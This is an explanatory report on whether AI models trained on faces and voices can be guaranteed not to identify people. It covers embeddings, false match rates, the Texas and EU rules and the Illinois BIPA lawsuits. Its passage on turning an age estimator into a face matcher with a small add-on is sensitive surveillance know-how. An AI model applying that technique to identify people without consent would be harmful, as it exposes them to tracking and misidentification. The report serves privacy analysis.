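# Can a model trained on personal biometrics be guaranteed not to identify people?

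## What it means for a model to identify someone, and what counts as a guarantee

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their face, voice, fingerprints, irises or the way they walk. Phones that unlock by face use it, as do passport gates. A biometric identifier is a measurement of the body that can tell one person from another, though statutes define the term differently. Companies also want to train AI models on faces and voices, including models for tasks other than recognition, such as estimating age, transcribing speech or describing pictures.

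Some laws permit training a model on personal biometrics provided that nobody uses the resulting system to identify anyone. The question is whether training can be separated from identification in this way, and whether anyone could guarantee that separation. This report covers the laws first, then experiments on what models retain about the people in their training data and how well they recognise everyone else, and finally the available mathematical, technical and institutional guarantees. All of this depends on what "identify" and "guarantee" mean.

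### From a face to a match

Modern face recognition software finds the face in a photograph, crops it and passes it to a neural network. The network computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar numbers. The system then compares embeddings rather than the pictures themselves. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) described an early network of this type at Google that turned each face into 128 numbers. The network was trained on triplets of pictures, two of one person (the anchor and the positive) and one of somebody else (the negative). Training aimed to make the squared distance between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive more than 0.2 smaller than the squared distance between those of the anchor and the negative. It used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people.

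The procedure requires pictures sorted by person, but no names. Schroff and colleagues tested the network on about a million images of people who were not in the training set, because its purpose was to compare new faces. The network was able to apply what it had learned from 8 million people to others.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it lies between −1 and 1. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 128, photographs at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, with no division needed because both vectors have length 1. Photographs at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures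 rank pairs in the same order, as *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on the private release of similarity scores, points out. In FaceNet's published illustration, a squared distance of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, separates every same-person pair from every different-person pair.

A system declares a match when the similarity between two samples reaches a threshold that the system's owner chooses. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which benchmarks these algorithms, treats that choice as a matter of policy. Lowering the threshold raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly calls a match, while raising it makes the system reject more genuine pairs. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO,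 warns that such systems can never establish anyone's identity with certainty, because two samples from the same person are never exactly alike.

Voice recognition follows the same steps. In an example from the ICO, an employer buys software that transcribes meetings and attributes each remark to a speaker. Staff first supply voice samples, and the software stores an embedding of each person's voice. These embeddings are templates because they are kept for later comparison. During a meeting, the software computes new embeddings and compares them with the stored ones. The gallery is the set of templates or labelled images that a system compares an unknown person against.

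Verification means deciding whether two samples come from the same person, as a passport gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Identification means finding which person in a gallery, if any, a sample comes from. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, puts both under "biometric recognition". If a company promises "no identification" in this technical sense, its promise may not cover verification.

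*A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the usual rule for identification. The system computes the photograph's similarity to everyone in the gallery and returns the label of the most similar person if that similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it returns "not recognised". The threshold is needed because someone in the gallery always scores highest, even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a further check. It takes the top candidate, finds where that candidate's other photographs rank in the search, and trains a classifier on those ranks to predict whether the searched person is in the gallery. Presumably, if the match is correct, the person's other photographs should also rank high.

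### One search among ten million people

Take a false match rate of one in a million, which according to Grother is roughly what Apple claims for Face ID. For verification that is excellent: a random stranger who picks up the phone has one chance in a million of opening it. Now use the same model, at the same threshold, to search a gallery of ten million people for somebody who is not in it. The search makes ten million comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match:

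10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 false matches on average.

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the size of the gallery. This formula, from NIST's 2022 note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, gives about 99.995% here. It assumes the comparisons are independent, but the average of ten false matches does not depend on that assumption. If the person is in the gallery after all and the system finds them, it will also return an average of ten strangers. The person may well have the highest score, but passing the threshold no longer distinguishes them from the strangers.

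The owner can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system will then miss more of the people it should find. For only one search in a thousand to produce a false match in this gallery, the false match rate has to fall to one in ten billion. A smaller gallery also helps, up to a point. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and the same false match rate of one in a million. One search in 2,000 produces a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino wrongly flags five of them. NIST cautions that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by N separate comparisons, and some keep false matches roughly constant as the gallery grows. Only trial searches can show how often these algorithms produce a false match. Grother also cites NIST's 2019 finding that false match rates were higher for women, for East Asians and Africans, and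 for the old and the very young.

So the same model comes close to certainty among 500 people but returns a list of candidates among ten million. Whether it identifies someone depends on the gallery, the threshold and what else the searcher knows. A list of eleven is nearly as good as an identification for a searcher who also knows which town the person lives in. Knowing the person's age and sex helps less, because strangers who match tend to share them. A claim that a model cannot identify people is incomplete unless it includes the number of people in the gallery.

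### Four senses of "identify"

The word also covers four things a model might do. Below, "training subject" means a person whose images or recordings were in the training data.

1. Reproduction: the model outputs a training subject's face, voice or other data.
2. Membership disclosure: the model's outputs or parameters reveal that a person was a training subject.
3. Matching: the model tells whether two samples show the same person, including people absent from the training data.
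4. Naming: the model attaches a name to a face or voice.

Reproduction and membership disclosure affect only training subjects. The harm from a disclosure depends on the dataset. Revealing that someone's voice was in a collection of recordings from a psychiatric clinic is much more harmful than revealing that a film star's face was in a collection of press photographs. Matching affects anyone whose face or voice can be recorded, which in practice is almost everyone. Naming affects people whose names the model can retrieve. For a model working alone, these are mostly people who appeared often in captioned training pictures, but for a model with access to a gallery or web search, they are the people in the gallery or on the web.

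A model can identify people in one of these four senses without doing so in another. A network like FaceNet can match photos of people who were not in its training data, but it outputs no faces or names. An image generator might reproduce a training photograph and still be useless for comparing two others. A limit on what a model reveals about its training subjects, however strict, therefore does not limit matching, because matching works on people who were never in the data.

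A guarantee that counts only correct identifications leaves out lookalikes who are mistaken for someone else. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images for the most similar picture of a different person for each suspect, to test how well people choose from a police lineup that contains it. A larger gallery can contain a closer lookalike. Real searches can harm the lookalike. Grother cites the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after face recognition misidentified them.

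Lookalikes also make it hard to tell whether a model has reproduced a training subject's face. Suppose an image generator trained on ten million people produces a face, and an auditor compares it with every training subject at a false match rate of one in a million. If an invented face matches real people as often as strangers match each other, it will match about ten training subjects. A match by itself is therefore not evidence of copying, and the auditor also has to know how often the same face matches people who were not in the training data.

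A chatbot can also name a public figure from a caption. Suppose a user gives it a press photograph with a senator's name printed underneath, and its answer contains the name. The name may have come from the text alone, which can be tested by swapping the caption. If the name in the answer changes to match, the face contributed nothing. Naming the senator this way would break a promise that the model "does not name people in photographs", but not a promise that it "does not name people from their faces". If the chatbot still names the senator with the caption cropped off, it has attached a name to a face. It has probably also disclosed that pictures of the senator were in the training data, though for a senator this is not sensitive information.

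A person can also be singled out without being named. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) gave openly available models two photographs and asked, yes or no, whether they showed the same person. A shop that links today's visitor to last Tuesday's is doing the same kind of matching, and the ICO's view is that this singles the person out even if the shop never learns who they are. The labels in a gallery don't have to be names either. One of Grother's examples is "Unknown seen London 2005-07-07". Anyone who has one labelled photograph of the person, from a staff page or a wedding album, can then use a model that matches faces to find the name, even if the model never outputs names.

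### The parts of a guarantee

To be checkable, a guarantee that a model does not identify people needs five parts: the property promised (which of the four senses), the people protected, the access an attacker has, a numerical bound, and the evidence. A complete guarantee might be a proof that, for every person in the training data, an attacker who holds the full weights has at most a 52% chance of correctly guessing whether that person was included, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This guarantee concerns membership disclosure and protects only the people in the training data, not a passer-by whom somebody wants to recognise.

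The attacker's kind of access makes the largest practical difference. With query access, an attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, and the provider can log, limit or refuse requests and change the model later. With weight access, the attacker has a copy of the model that the provider cannot recall, and can read the numbers in every internal layer, train away the refusals, attach new parts and run as many trials as they can pay for.

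Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, argues that models built to estimate age from a face cannot identify individuals. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which develops one of the age estimators tested. The test measured whether numbers taken from inside such a model can be used to tell if two photographs show the same person. On the standard benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1%, Sumsub's estimator missed 27% of genuine pairs, compared with 0.23% for a dedicated recognition network.

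Marshalkin's bound comes from official requirements. US federal guidelines for identity checks call for a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 with fewer than 5% of genuine pairs missed, and the EU's border system for one in 2,000 with fewer than 1% missed. The age estimators fall far short, so it is true that they "cannot identify individuals" at a border gate. That claim is doubtful for an office, because a model can miss these minimums for reliable recognition and still be good enough for a small gallery. Among 20 colleagues, a false match rate of 1% produces an average of 0.2 false matches per search, and a matcher with the estimator's error rates would find the right person nearly three times in four if the photographs were as easy as those in the benchmark. The estimator did worse on harder photographs, missing 97% of genuine pairs taken 30 years apart and 80% of those that paired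 a frontal view with a profile.

The 27% also depends on what the attacker does with the weights. In a second experiment, Marshalkin kept the estimator's weights fixed and trained a small add-on with photographs sorted by person. Misses on the same benchmark fell from 27% to 2%. Marshalkin replies that the add-on makes a new face recognition system, and that by the same logic ordinary photographs would count as biometric data, since anyone can train a recogniser that works on them. This has some force as an argument about legal categories, but it is less help to the person in the photograph, who is recognised either way. I think a stronger defence would be that an attacker with these skills can download a dedicated recognition network that works better, so releasing the age estimator adds little to what the attacker can already do. That defence is about added risk, though, and doesn't guarantee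 that the model can't identify people.

The last part is the evidence, which is either a test or a proof. The number of comparisons limits what a test can show. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 3,000 pairs of different people, so at a false match rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one pair would be falsely matched on average. Marshalkin reports the main results at 1% for that reason. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no false matches in n independent comparisons, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n. Three thousand comparisons without a false match therefore support a limit of one in a thousand, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. Schroff and colleagues compared 100,000 images with 100,000 others, which gives ten billion pairs, but pairs that share images are far from independent.

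Even a very large test covers only the attacks that somebody has run so far. A guarantee must cover every attack possible within the stated access, because an attacker will pick the one that works. Marshalkin's two experiments, run on the same weights, show the difference. The first gave a miss rate of 27% and the second gave 2%, so anyone who had stopped after the first would have reported 27% for a model that could already reach 2%. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided its assumptions hold and the property it proves is the one people care about.

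Later algorithms can also match photographs that earlier ones could not. Grother reports the scores that four algorithms gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one of these returned a score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the same photographs scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

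## Laws that ask what a system is used for

A purpose test is a legal rule that depends on what people use a system for. Section 503.001 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code has contained one for AI since 1 January 2026. The section is the clearest example of a law that permits training on biometrics but restricts identification.

### The Texas exemption

The Texas law took effect in 2009, and lawyers call it CUBI, after the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifiers Act. The current text, in the Texas Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. A company must inform people and get their consent before it captures such an identifier for a commercial purpose. It must then protect the identifier, may disclose it only in a few situations, and must destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting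 it expires. The state attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation.

In 2025 the legislature added exemptions for AI through HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Subsection (e)(2) exempts the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing, evaluating or offering AI models. The exemption does not apply to a system "used or deployed for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

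That list omits capture, the act that requires consent. A company that measures faces to train a model might therefore still need consent, unless courts treat capture as a kind of processing. Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy* takes the broader view that developers are exempt from CUBI when they train on biometrics. HB 149 also provides that a picture on the internet is not in itself evidence of consent unless the person in it made it public. That rule would matter much less to AI developers if the exemption covered capture.

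The section does not define "uniquely identifying" either. A phone that checks whether the person holding it is its owner performs verification, and a court could rule either way on whether that counts as unique identification. Reproducing a training subject's face, or revealing that someone was in the training data, would rarely count, because hardly anyone deploys a system for those purposes. In practice, the test covers only the intentional matching or naming of people.

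Even a system meant to identify people can be exempt. Subsection (e)(3) covers AI systems developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, identity theft, harassment or "any other illegal activity", or to keep a system secure. A shop could apparently compare every customer's face with a list of known shoplifters without asking for consent. The definition of an AI system in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* is broad enough to include ordinary face recognition software. The industry wanted this exemption. According to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), CUBI had left "commercial purpose" undefined, and some vendors had kept security products out of Texas because of the uncertainty.

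Subsection (f) deals with identifiers that a company captured for training and later uses for something else. If the later use is commercial and no exemption covers it, whoever possesses the identifier is subject to the section's penalties and its rules on possession and destruction. Subsection (f) does not list consent among these requirements. Biometric Update and the Security Industry Association both say that consent duties return once a company deploys the system for identification. They may be right, because the exemption in (e)(2) then fails and the whole section applies. But the section requires consent before capture, which may have happened years earlier.

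### How the test moved from training to use

Earlier drafts applied the purpose test to a different act, the training, processing or storage itself. *H.B. No. 3755*, by state representative Capriglione, exempted these AI activities "unless performed for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". *H.B. No. 149*, by Capriglione, Button and colleagues, kept that test in the version the House passed on 23 April 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025). Less than a month later, the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) described a committee substitute with the wording that became law.

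| | HB 3755 as introduced | HB 149 as the House passed it | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption fails if | the purpose of the training, processing or storage is to identify someone | the purpose of the training, processing or storage is to identify someone | someone uses or deploys a system to identify someone |
| Later uses that restore duties | any separate commercial purpose | any commercial purpose | a commercial purpose outside the exemptions |
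| Security and anti-fraud exemption | no | no | yes |

Under HB 3755, a network like FaceNet would probably have failed the test because Google trained it to tell people apart. A model that describes facial expressions would have passed, whatever anyone did with it later. But under the enacted wording, a company can train a face recogniser, evaluate it and offer it for sale within the exemption until somebody uses it to identify people. The expression model might lose its exemption through a use its developer never intended.

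### What the exemption assumes

The exemption protects no one unless training and identifying are separate acts, and whether they are is mostly a legal choice. Training a recogniser involves comparing millions of pairs of photographs, but nobody learns who a stranger is from this, and a legislature can decide that only the later search matters. Whether verification counts as identification and whether catching thieves justifies a search are also legal choices.

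The exemption also assumes that a model not meant for identification holds no identifiers, which experiments can test. If someone could recover a training subject's face from the weights, the company would still have a record of that face after deleting the photographs, and the exemption would have removed its duty to protect that record. The assumption is also doubtful if someone can use the model's internal values to tell strangers apart. Marshalkin's age estimator needed only a small add-on to match faces well, which suggests that a model's purpose is poor evidence of what others can do with its layers.

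Where a law asks what a system is used for, a guarantee means that any ability the model has to identify people will stay unused. That is also a factual claim, but it depends more on what people do than on the model, and a provider cannot prevent someone who has downloaded the weights from using that ability.

Enforcing a law about use also requires someone who can check how a system is used. HB 149 gives the attorney general some means of checking in chapter 552, a separate part of the code. After a complaint through an official website, the attorney general can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, intended use and outputs, along with its known limitations and any metrics the company uses to evaluate it. The act does not require a company to measure how well its model matches faces, and a company that has never done so has no such metric to provide. The attorney general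 must wait 60 days before suing under that chapter, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time.

These powers might not apply to CUBI. Chapter 552 treats a violation of section 503.001 as a violation of its own section on biometric data, which suggests that they do apply, but the rest of that section concerns only government bodies.

### Two firms and one set of weights

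Suppose firm A collects selfies from a million people in Texas and trains a model that writes captions for facial expressions, such as "smiling, eyebrows raised". It publishes the weights, and firm B downloads them, trains an add-on with photographs sorted by person, and sells a service that finds people from a snapshot. If B's system were as accurate as the age estimator with its add-on, and the photographs were as easy as those in the benchmark, B could search 300 staff portraits and find the right person about 98 times in 100, though each search would also return three strangers on average.

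Subsection (e)(2) does not specify whose purpose counts. Read literally, it ends A's exemption when anyone uses the system to identify people, so the section could apply to A because of a decision by a company A has never heard of. A would reply that B's add-on and gallery create a different system, much as Marshalkin argues about age estimators. A would also reply that nobody has used its own system to identify anyone.

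The alternative is to judge each company by its own purpose, which keeps A exempt and makes B responsible. Another part of HB 149 gives this reading some support, because a defendant in an action under chapter 552 is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy lists this protection among the act's exemptions. The protection does not settle the question, however, because section 503.001 has its own penalty clause and no similar protection.

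If each company is responsible for its own purpose, B needs consent from the people in its gallery, because it captures their face geometry when it computes their templates. It probably also needs consent from the person in the snapshot. It has no duties to the million people whose selfies trained the model, unless the weights contain their identifiers.

The statute is also unclear about when A's exemption would end. It could be when B runs its first search or when B puts the service on sale, and A may not know of either. If the exemption ends while A still has the selfies and the face measurements it took from them, A must destroy the measurements within a year after the purpose for collecting them expires. A can argue that the purpose has not expired, because it collected them to train captioning models and trains a new one every year. Subsection (f) may not help, because it applies when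 someone uses a captured identifier for a new commercial purpose, and B has used only the weights.

If A does have to destroy the identifiers, it can delete the selfies and the measurements without changing the weights, and B's service will work as before. A could also retrain the model without a particular person's pictures. With a million people in the training data, this would hardly affect how well the model tells faces apart. B could probably still recognise that person, since FaceNet could match people who were never in its training data. A could delete the whole model, but B would still have its copy.

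Destroying an identifier in an ordinary database means erasing an entry, but a trained model has no such entry, because each picture slightly changes a great many weights and no part of the file corresponds to one person. The section does not define "destroy", so a court would have to decide how much A must do to comply.

### The European rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines purpose with capability. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. This definition is a capability test, a legal rule that depends on whether anyone could identify the person.

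Article 9(1) prohibits processing special categories of data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. It covers biometric data only when they are processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Recital 51, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds that photographs count as biometric data only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Authentication is a form of verification, so the European text is clearer than the Texas one about unlocking a phone.

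Firm A's selfies would be ordinary personal data under these rules if A used them only to train a captioning model. A would still need a lawful basis for using them and would have to keep them secure. Texas also has a general privacy law that covers biometric data, but the exemption removes the duties specific to biometrics.

The GDPR has a better answer to whose purpose counts. It places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. B is the controller of its own searches and needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent. B's purpose does not change the legal status of what A did earlier. European regulators apply a capability test to the separate question of whether A's published weights are themselves personal data.

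These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Lexgo describes two proposed additions to the exceptions in Article 9. One would permit verification with biometric data when both the data and the means of verification stay under the person's control, as with a face template stored on that person's phone. The other would let AI developers process sensitive data they encounter incidentally during training, if they take protective measures.

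The package also has a clause confirming that companies may process personal data for AI without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* and *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, welcomed the exception for verification but saw no need for this clause.

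None of these GDPR changes is law yet. A separate part of the package, on deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position allows the use of sensitive data for biometric verification and AI training, with new safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when it has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

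The Council's version of the training exception would allow sensitive data in a training set only if they are there incidentally, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception would do little for a company building a face recogniser, because such a company collects faces deliberately. Firm A would not need it for ordinary selfies, which fall outside Article 9. The legitimate-interest clause matters more to A. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, objects that this clause would let companies use nearly all personal data for AI, and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties.

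If a company cannot delete data, the fallback rule covers what its model reproduces from the training set, so the company could comply fully while the model still matches people who are not in that set. The rule might still limit what A can publish, because releasing weights that contain somebody's sensitive data would pass those data to third parties.

### For and against a purpose test

A purpose test can allow products that use faces and voices without identifying anyone, such as drowsiness alarms for drivers or software that describes expressions to blind people. Developers may need data from many people to make these products work for everyone. Colorado's law, which took effect in July 2025, takes the opposite approach. According to Biometric Update, it requires companies to get consent before they collect any biometric data. Such a rule is close to a ban for developers who train on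 data from millions of strangers.

A capability test could also cover too many models. If a small add-on lets an age estimator match faces, a similar one may do the same for many other models that process faces in detail. A purpose test puts the duties on the company that runs the search, which chose to identify people and knows who is in its gallery. The company also leaves evidence, such as advertisements, invoices and search logs, which a court can assess more easily than a dispute about error rates.

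That evidence is easy to find when firm B advertises its service, but much harder when a stalker runs the downloaded weights on a laptop. An investigation under HB 149 starts with a complaint, and the person being looked for will usually not know about the search. The purpose can also change without any change to the model, so checking A's intentions when it publishes the weights offers no protection afterwards.

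A purpose test also misses harms that nobody intends. If A's captioning model leaked one of the selfies, the exemption would still apply, because nobody deployed the model to identify anyone. The rule gives A little reason to look for such leaks, because testing would create a record that the attorney general can demand, and A keeps the exemption without testing.

These objections count more against A's exemption than against B's liability. A legislature could hold B responsible for its searches and still require A to measure, before publishing the weights, how well the model matches strangers and whether it reproduces training pictures, two measurements that Texas does not require.

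## Laws that ask whether a person could be identified

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) dates from 2008 and covers much the same measurements as the Texas law, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It does not count photographs as identifiers. Before a private company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written permission. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The Act extends these duties to "biometric information", meaning anything a company derives from an identifier and uses to identify someone.

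Illinois also lets the people affected sue, whereas in Texas only the attorney general can. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A class action for 100,000 people could therefore claim $100 million for one negligent violation each. *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), by Loevy, a law firm that represents people suing Meta, lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram and the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 under CUBI, before Texas added its exemption for AI.

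BIPA does not specify whether a scan still counts as an identifier if nobody can tell whose it is. Judges have had to decide, and they have interpreted the Act to cover a scan only if it can be used to identify someone.

### Facebook's face signatures

Clayton Zellmer has never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature analysed them. He sued the company, now called Meta. Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, described the feature as four steps:

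1. Detection: the software looks for faces in the photograph and crops any it finds.
2. Alignment: it centres the face, turns it to the front and adjusts its size.
3. Representation: it computes a "face signature", a string of numbers that represents that particular image of the face.
4. Classification: it compares the signature with stored templates of Facebook users and suggests a name if one matches. It then deletes the signature, whether or not it found a match.

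A face signature is an embedding, and the fourth step is identification against a small gallery. Facebook searched only among users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the person who uploaded the photograph. It made templates only for users, so it had none for Zellmer, who was not a user.

The trial judge had ruled for Meta because no company could get consent from every stranger who appears in a friend's photograph. The appeals court rejected that reasoning. The Act protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers, so it also protects people who have no dealings with the company.

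Meta still won, because of how the court read the word "identifier". Zellmer argued that every scan of face geometry is an identifier because the Act lists such scans by name. The court replied that a listed scan must also be able to identify someone, because that is what "identifier" means in ordinary English. A face scan that cannot identify anyone therefore falls outside the Act. The court relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and door knob. The Supreme Court refused to call these a chemical weapon, although they met the statute's definition of a toxic chemical.

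The judges added that their reading spares Meta a choice between abandoning key services and facing perpetual liability. This argument is odd, since the court had just said in the same opinion that the impracticality of compliance was no reason to narrow the Act.

The court also drew on a case against Apple, whose Photos app groups pictures by face. Apple argued that it did not use face scans to identify anyone, but an Illinois federal judge held that this was no defence if the scans could be used that way. To escape the Act on this ground, a company must therefore show that its data cannot identify people, even if it has never tried to identify anyone.

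On this point, Meta product manager Gary McCoy stated in a written declaration that the numbers in a face signature do not correspond to facial features or the distances between them, that nobody can reverse-engineer them, and that Facebook does not store them. Zellmer answered that a signature can predict a person's age and gender, that it includes the coordinates of the face within the photograph, and that Facebook switches on a "recognizable indicator" for such faces. The court found this insufficient, noting that gender only halves the number of candidates and that the system had once wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. It found no real dispute about the facts and ruled for Meta without a trial.

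The finding about reverse engineering gives weak support to this result, because recognition does not require turning an embedding back into a face. Facebook's fourth step only compared embeddings, and it worked well enough for the company to suggest names to users. Being able to rebuild a face would matter if someone stole the templates. The court also said that nobody could derive information about a person from the embeddings, which is hard to reconcile with its later assumption that they can be used to predict age and gender.

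Facebook could not name Zellmer because it had no template of him, but his signature was probably as informative as any user's. If Facebook had kept the signatures from two photographs of him, it could probably have determined that they came from the same man without knowing his name. Facebook prevented that comparison by deleting signatures immediately. The court did not rely on the deletion, however, and left open in a footnote whether creating a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it.

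A company that keeps its embeddings should therefore be wary of relying on *Zellmer*. The holding about the word "identifier" applies generally, but the finding that face signatures cannot identify people rests on "the record before us", in which neither side had provided an error rate. A future plaintiff could hire an expert to run several photographs of a non-user through the company's network and report how often they match each other and how often they match strangers.

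### Recordings that arrive with a name

Judge Susan Illston, a federal trial judge in California, applied the same rule to voices in *Delgado v. Meta* and let the case proceed. The plaintiff, an Illinois user of audio functions on Facebook and Messenger, claimed that Meta collected her voiceprint without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by Kaamel, a company that sells compliance services, dates the ruling to May 2026. The court unsealed the ruling on 25 June, and Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported it that day.

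Meta had asked for judgment without a trial, as in *Zellmer*. It argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify the plaintiff. Illston answered that BIPA "applies if it could", wording that goes back to the Apple case. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the evidence she cited that it could included links between recordings and user accounts, and systems that match data to people by probability. She also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, in which a person submits a voice sample under their name. The issue left for trial, according to *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026), is whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by their voices.

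The two rulings are consistent if we consider what each company had for a gallery. Facebook had no name to attach to Zellmer's face, but Delgado's recordings came from her own account. Enrolment does little more than attach a label to a sample, and an account can do the same. A company with many labelled recordings has most of what it needs for a gallery and lacks only the software that turns recordings into embeddings.

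Account links could also mislead a jury. If a voice message comes from Delgado's account, Meta can name the likely speaker without analysing her voice, just as a chatbot can read a senator's name from a caption. The relevant test would remove everything that connects a recording of her to her account, then check whether Meta's systems could find her among its other users. The result would depend on how many users the search covered.

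Meta tried to appeal before the trial. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) summarises Meta's legal question as whether a recording counts as a voiceprint just because its holder has the technical means to convert it into another type of data that could identify the speaker when combined with further data. The plaintiffs replied that the judge had simply left disputed facts about Meta's capabilities to the jury, according to MLex's *Meta shouldn't get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints, plaintiffs say* (2026). Illston refused the appeal in July. She held that *Zellmer* already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

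Meta's question still deserves an answer. Anyone with a labelled recording can download a speaker recognition model and compute an embedding of the recording. If that were enough to make a recording a voiceprint, every voicemail from a known caller would be one. Marshalkin made the same objection about photographs and face recognisers. The Illinois legislature dealt with it for photographs by excluding them, but it never defined "voiceprint", and Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes one.

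The law could distinguish between tools a company already runs and tools it could acquire. The evidence about Meta's own matching systems seems to concern the first kind. If only the first kind counted, companies would have a reason not to build such systems, but people would have little protection against a thief who copies the recordings and uses other software.

An earlier case suggests that a company can identify someone under BIPA without knowing their name, by recognising their voice when they return. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer complained about a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Kaamel reports that in 2022 the judge considered no single feature, such as pitch, volume or accent, sufficient to identify anyone. But the case could proceed because the customer also alleged that the system measured voices mechanically and used the results to recognise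 returning customers.

### Suits over training itself

Those cases concern what companies did with recordings and photographs of the people who sued. In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators went further and sued over the training of AI models. Yelovets counts nine related complaints in *When a voice becomes data*. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The seven plaintiffs in the Google case include the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers. They say Google extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of speech to build products that now compete with some of them, such as a text-to-speech service that publishers use in place of human narrators.

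The plaintiffs suing Google say that these voiceprints are in the parameters of its voice models, not in a database from which the company could delete them. In the complaint's words, "the biometric data and the product are the same thing". The plaintiffs want Google to destroy the voiceprints. If a court accepted their description, Google would have to delete or retrain its models. Under the Texas exemption, by contrast, CUBI does not require a company to destroy anything if nobody uses its AI to identify people.

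Their argument combines several factual claims. A company might compute an embedding of each speaker during training, for example to tell a speech generator whose voice to imitate, and then delete them all. That could violate BIPA even if the finished model retained nothing about any individual. Or the company might never compute embeddings, but the model might learn to produce a narrator's voice from the recordings alone. Proving one claim would not prove the other, and only information that remains in the weights would justify destroying a model.

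MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked the courts at the end of July to dismiss the cases. Meta mainly argues that the plaintiffs give no facts showing that it used their recordings. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google argues that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs allege no facts showing that it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice that the public would recognise as theirs.

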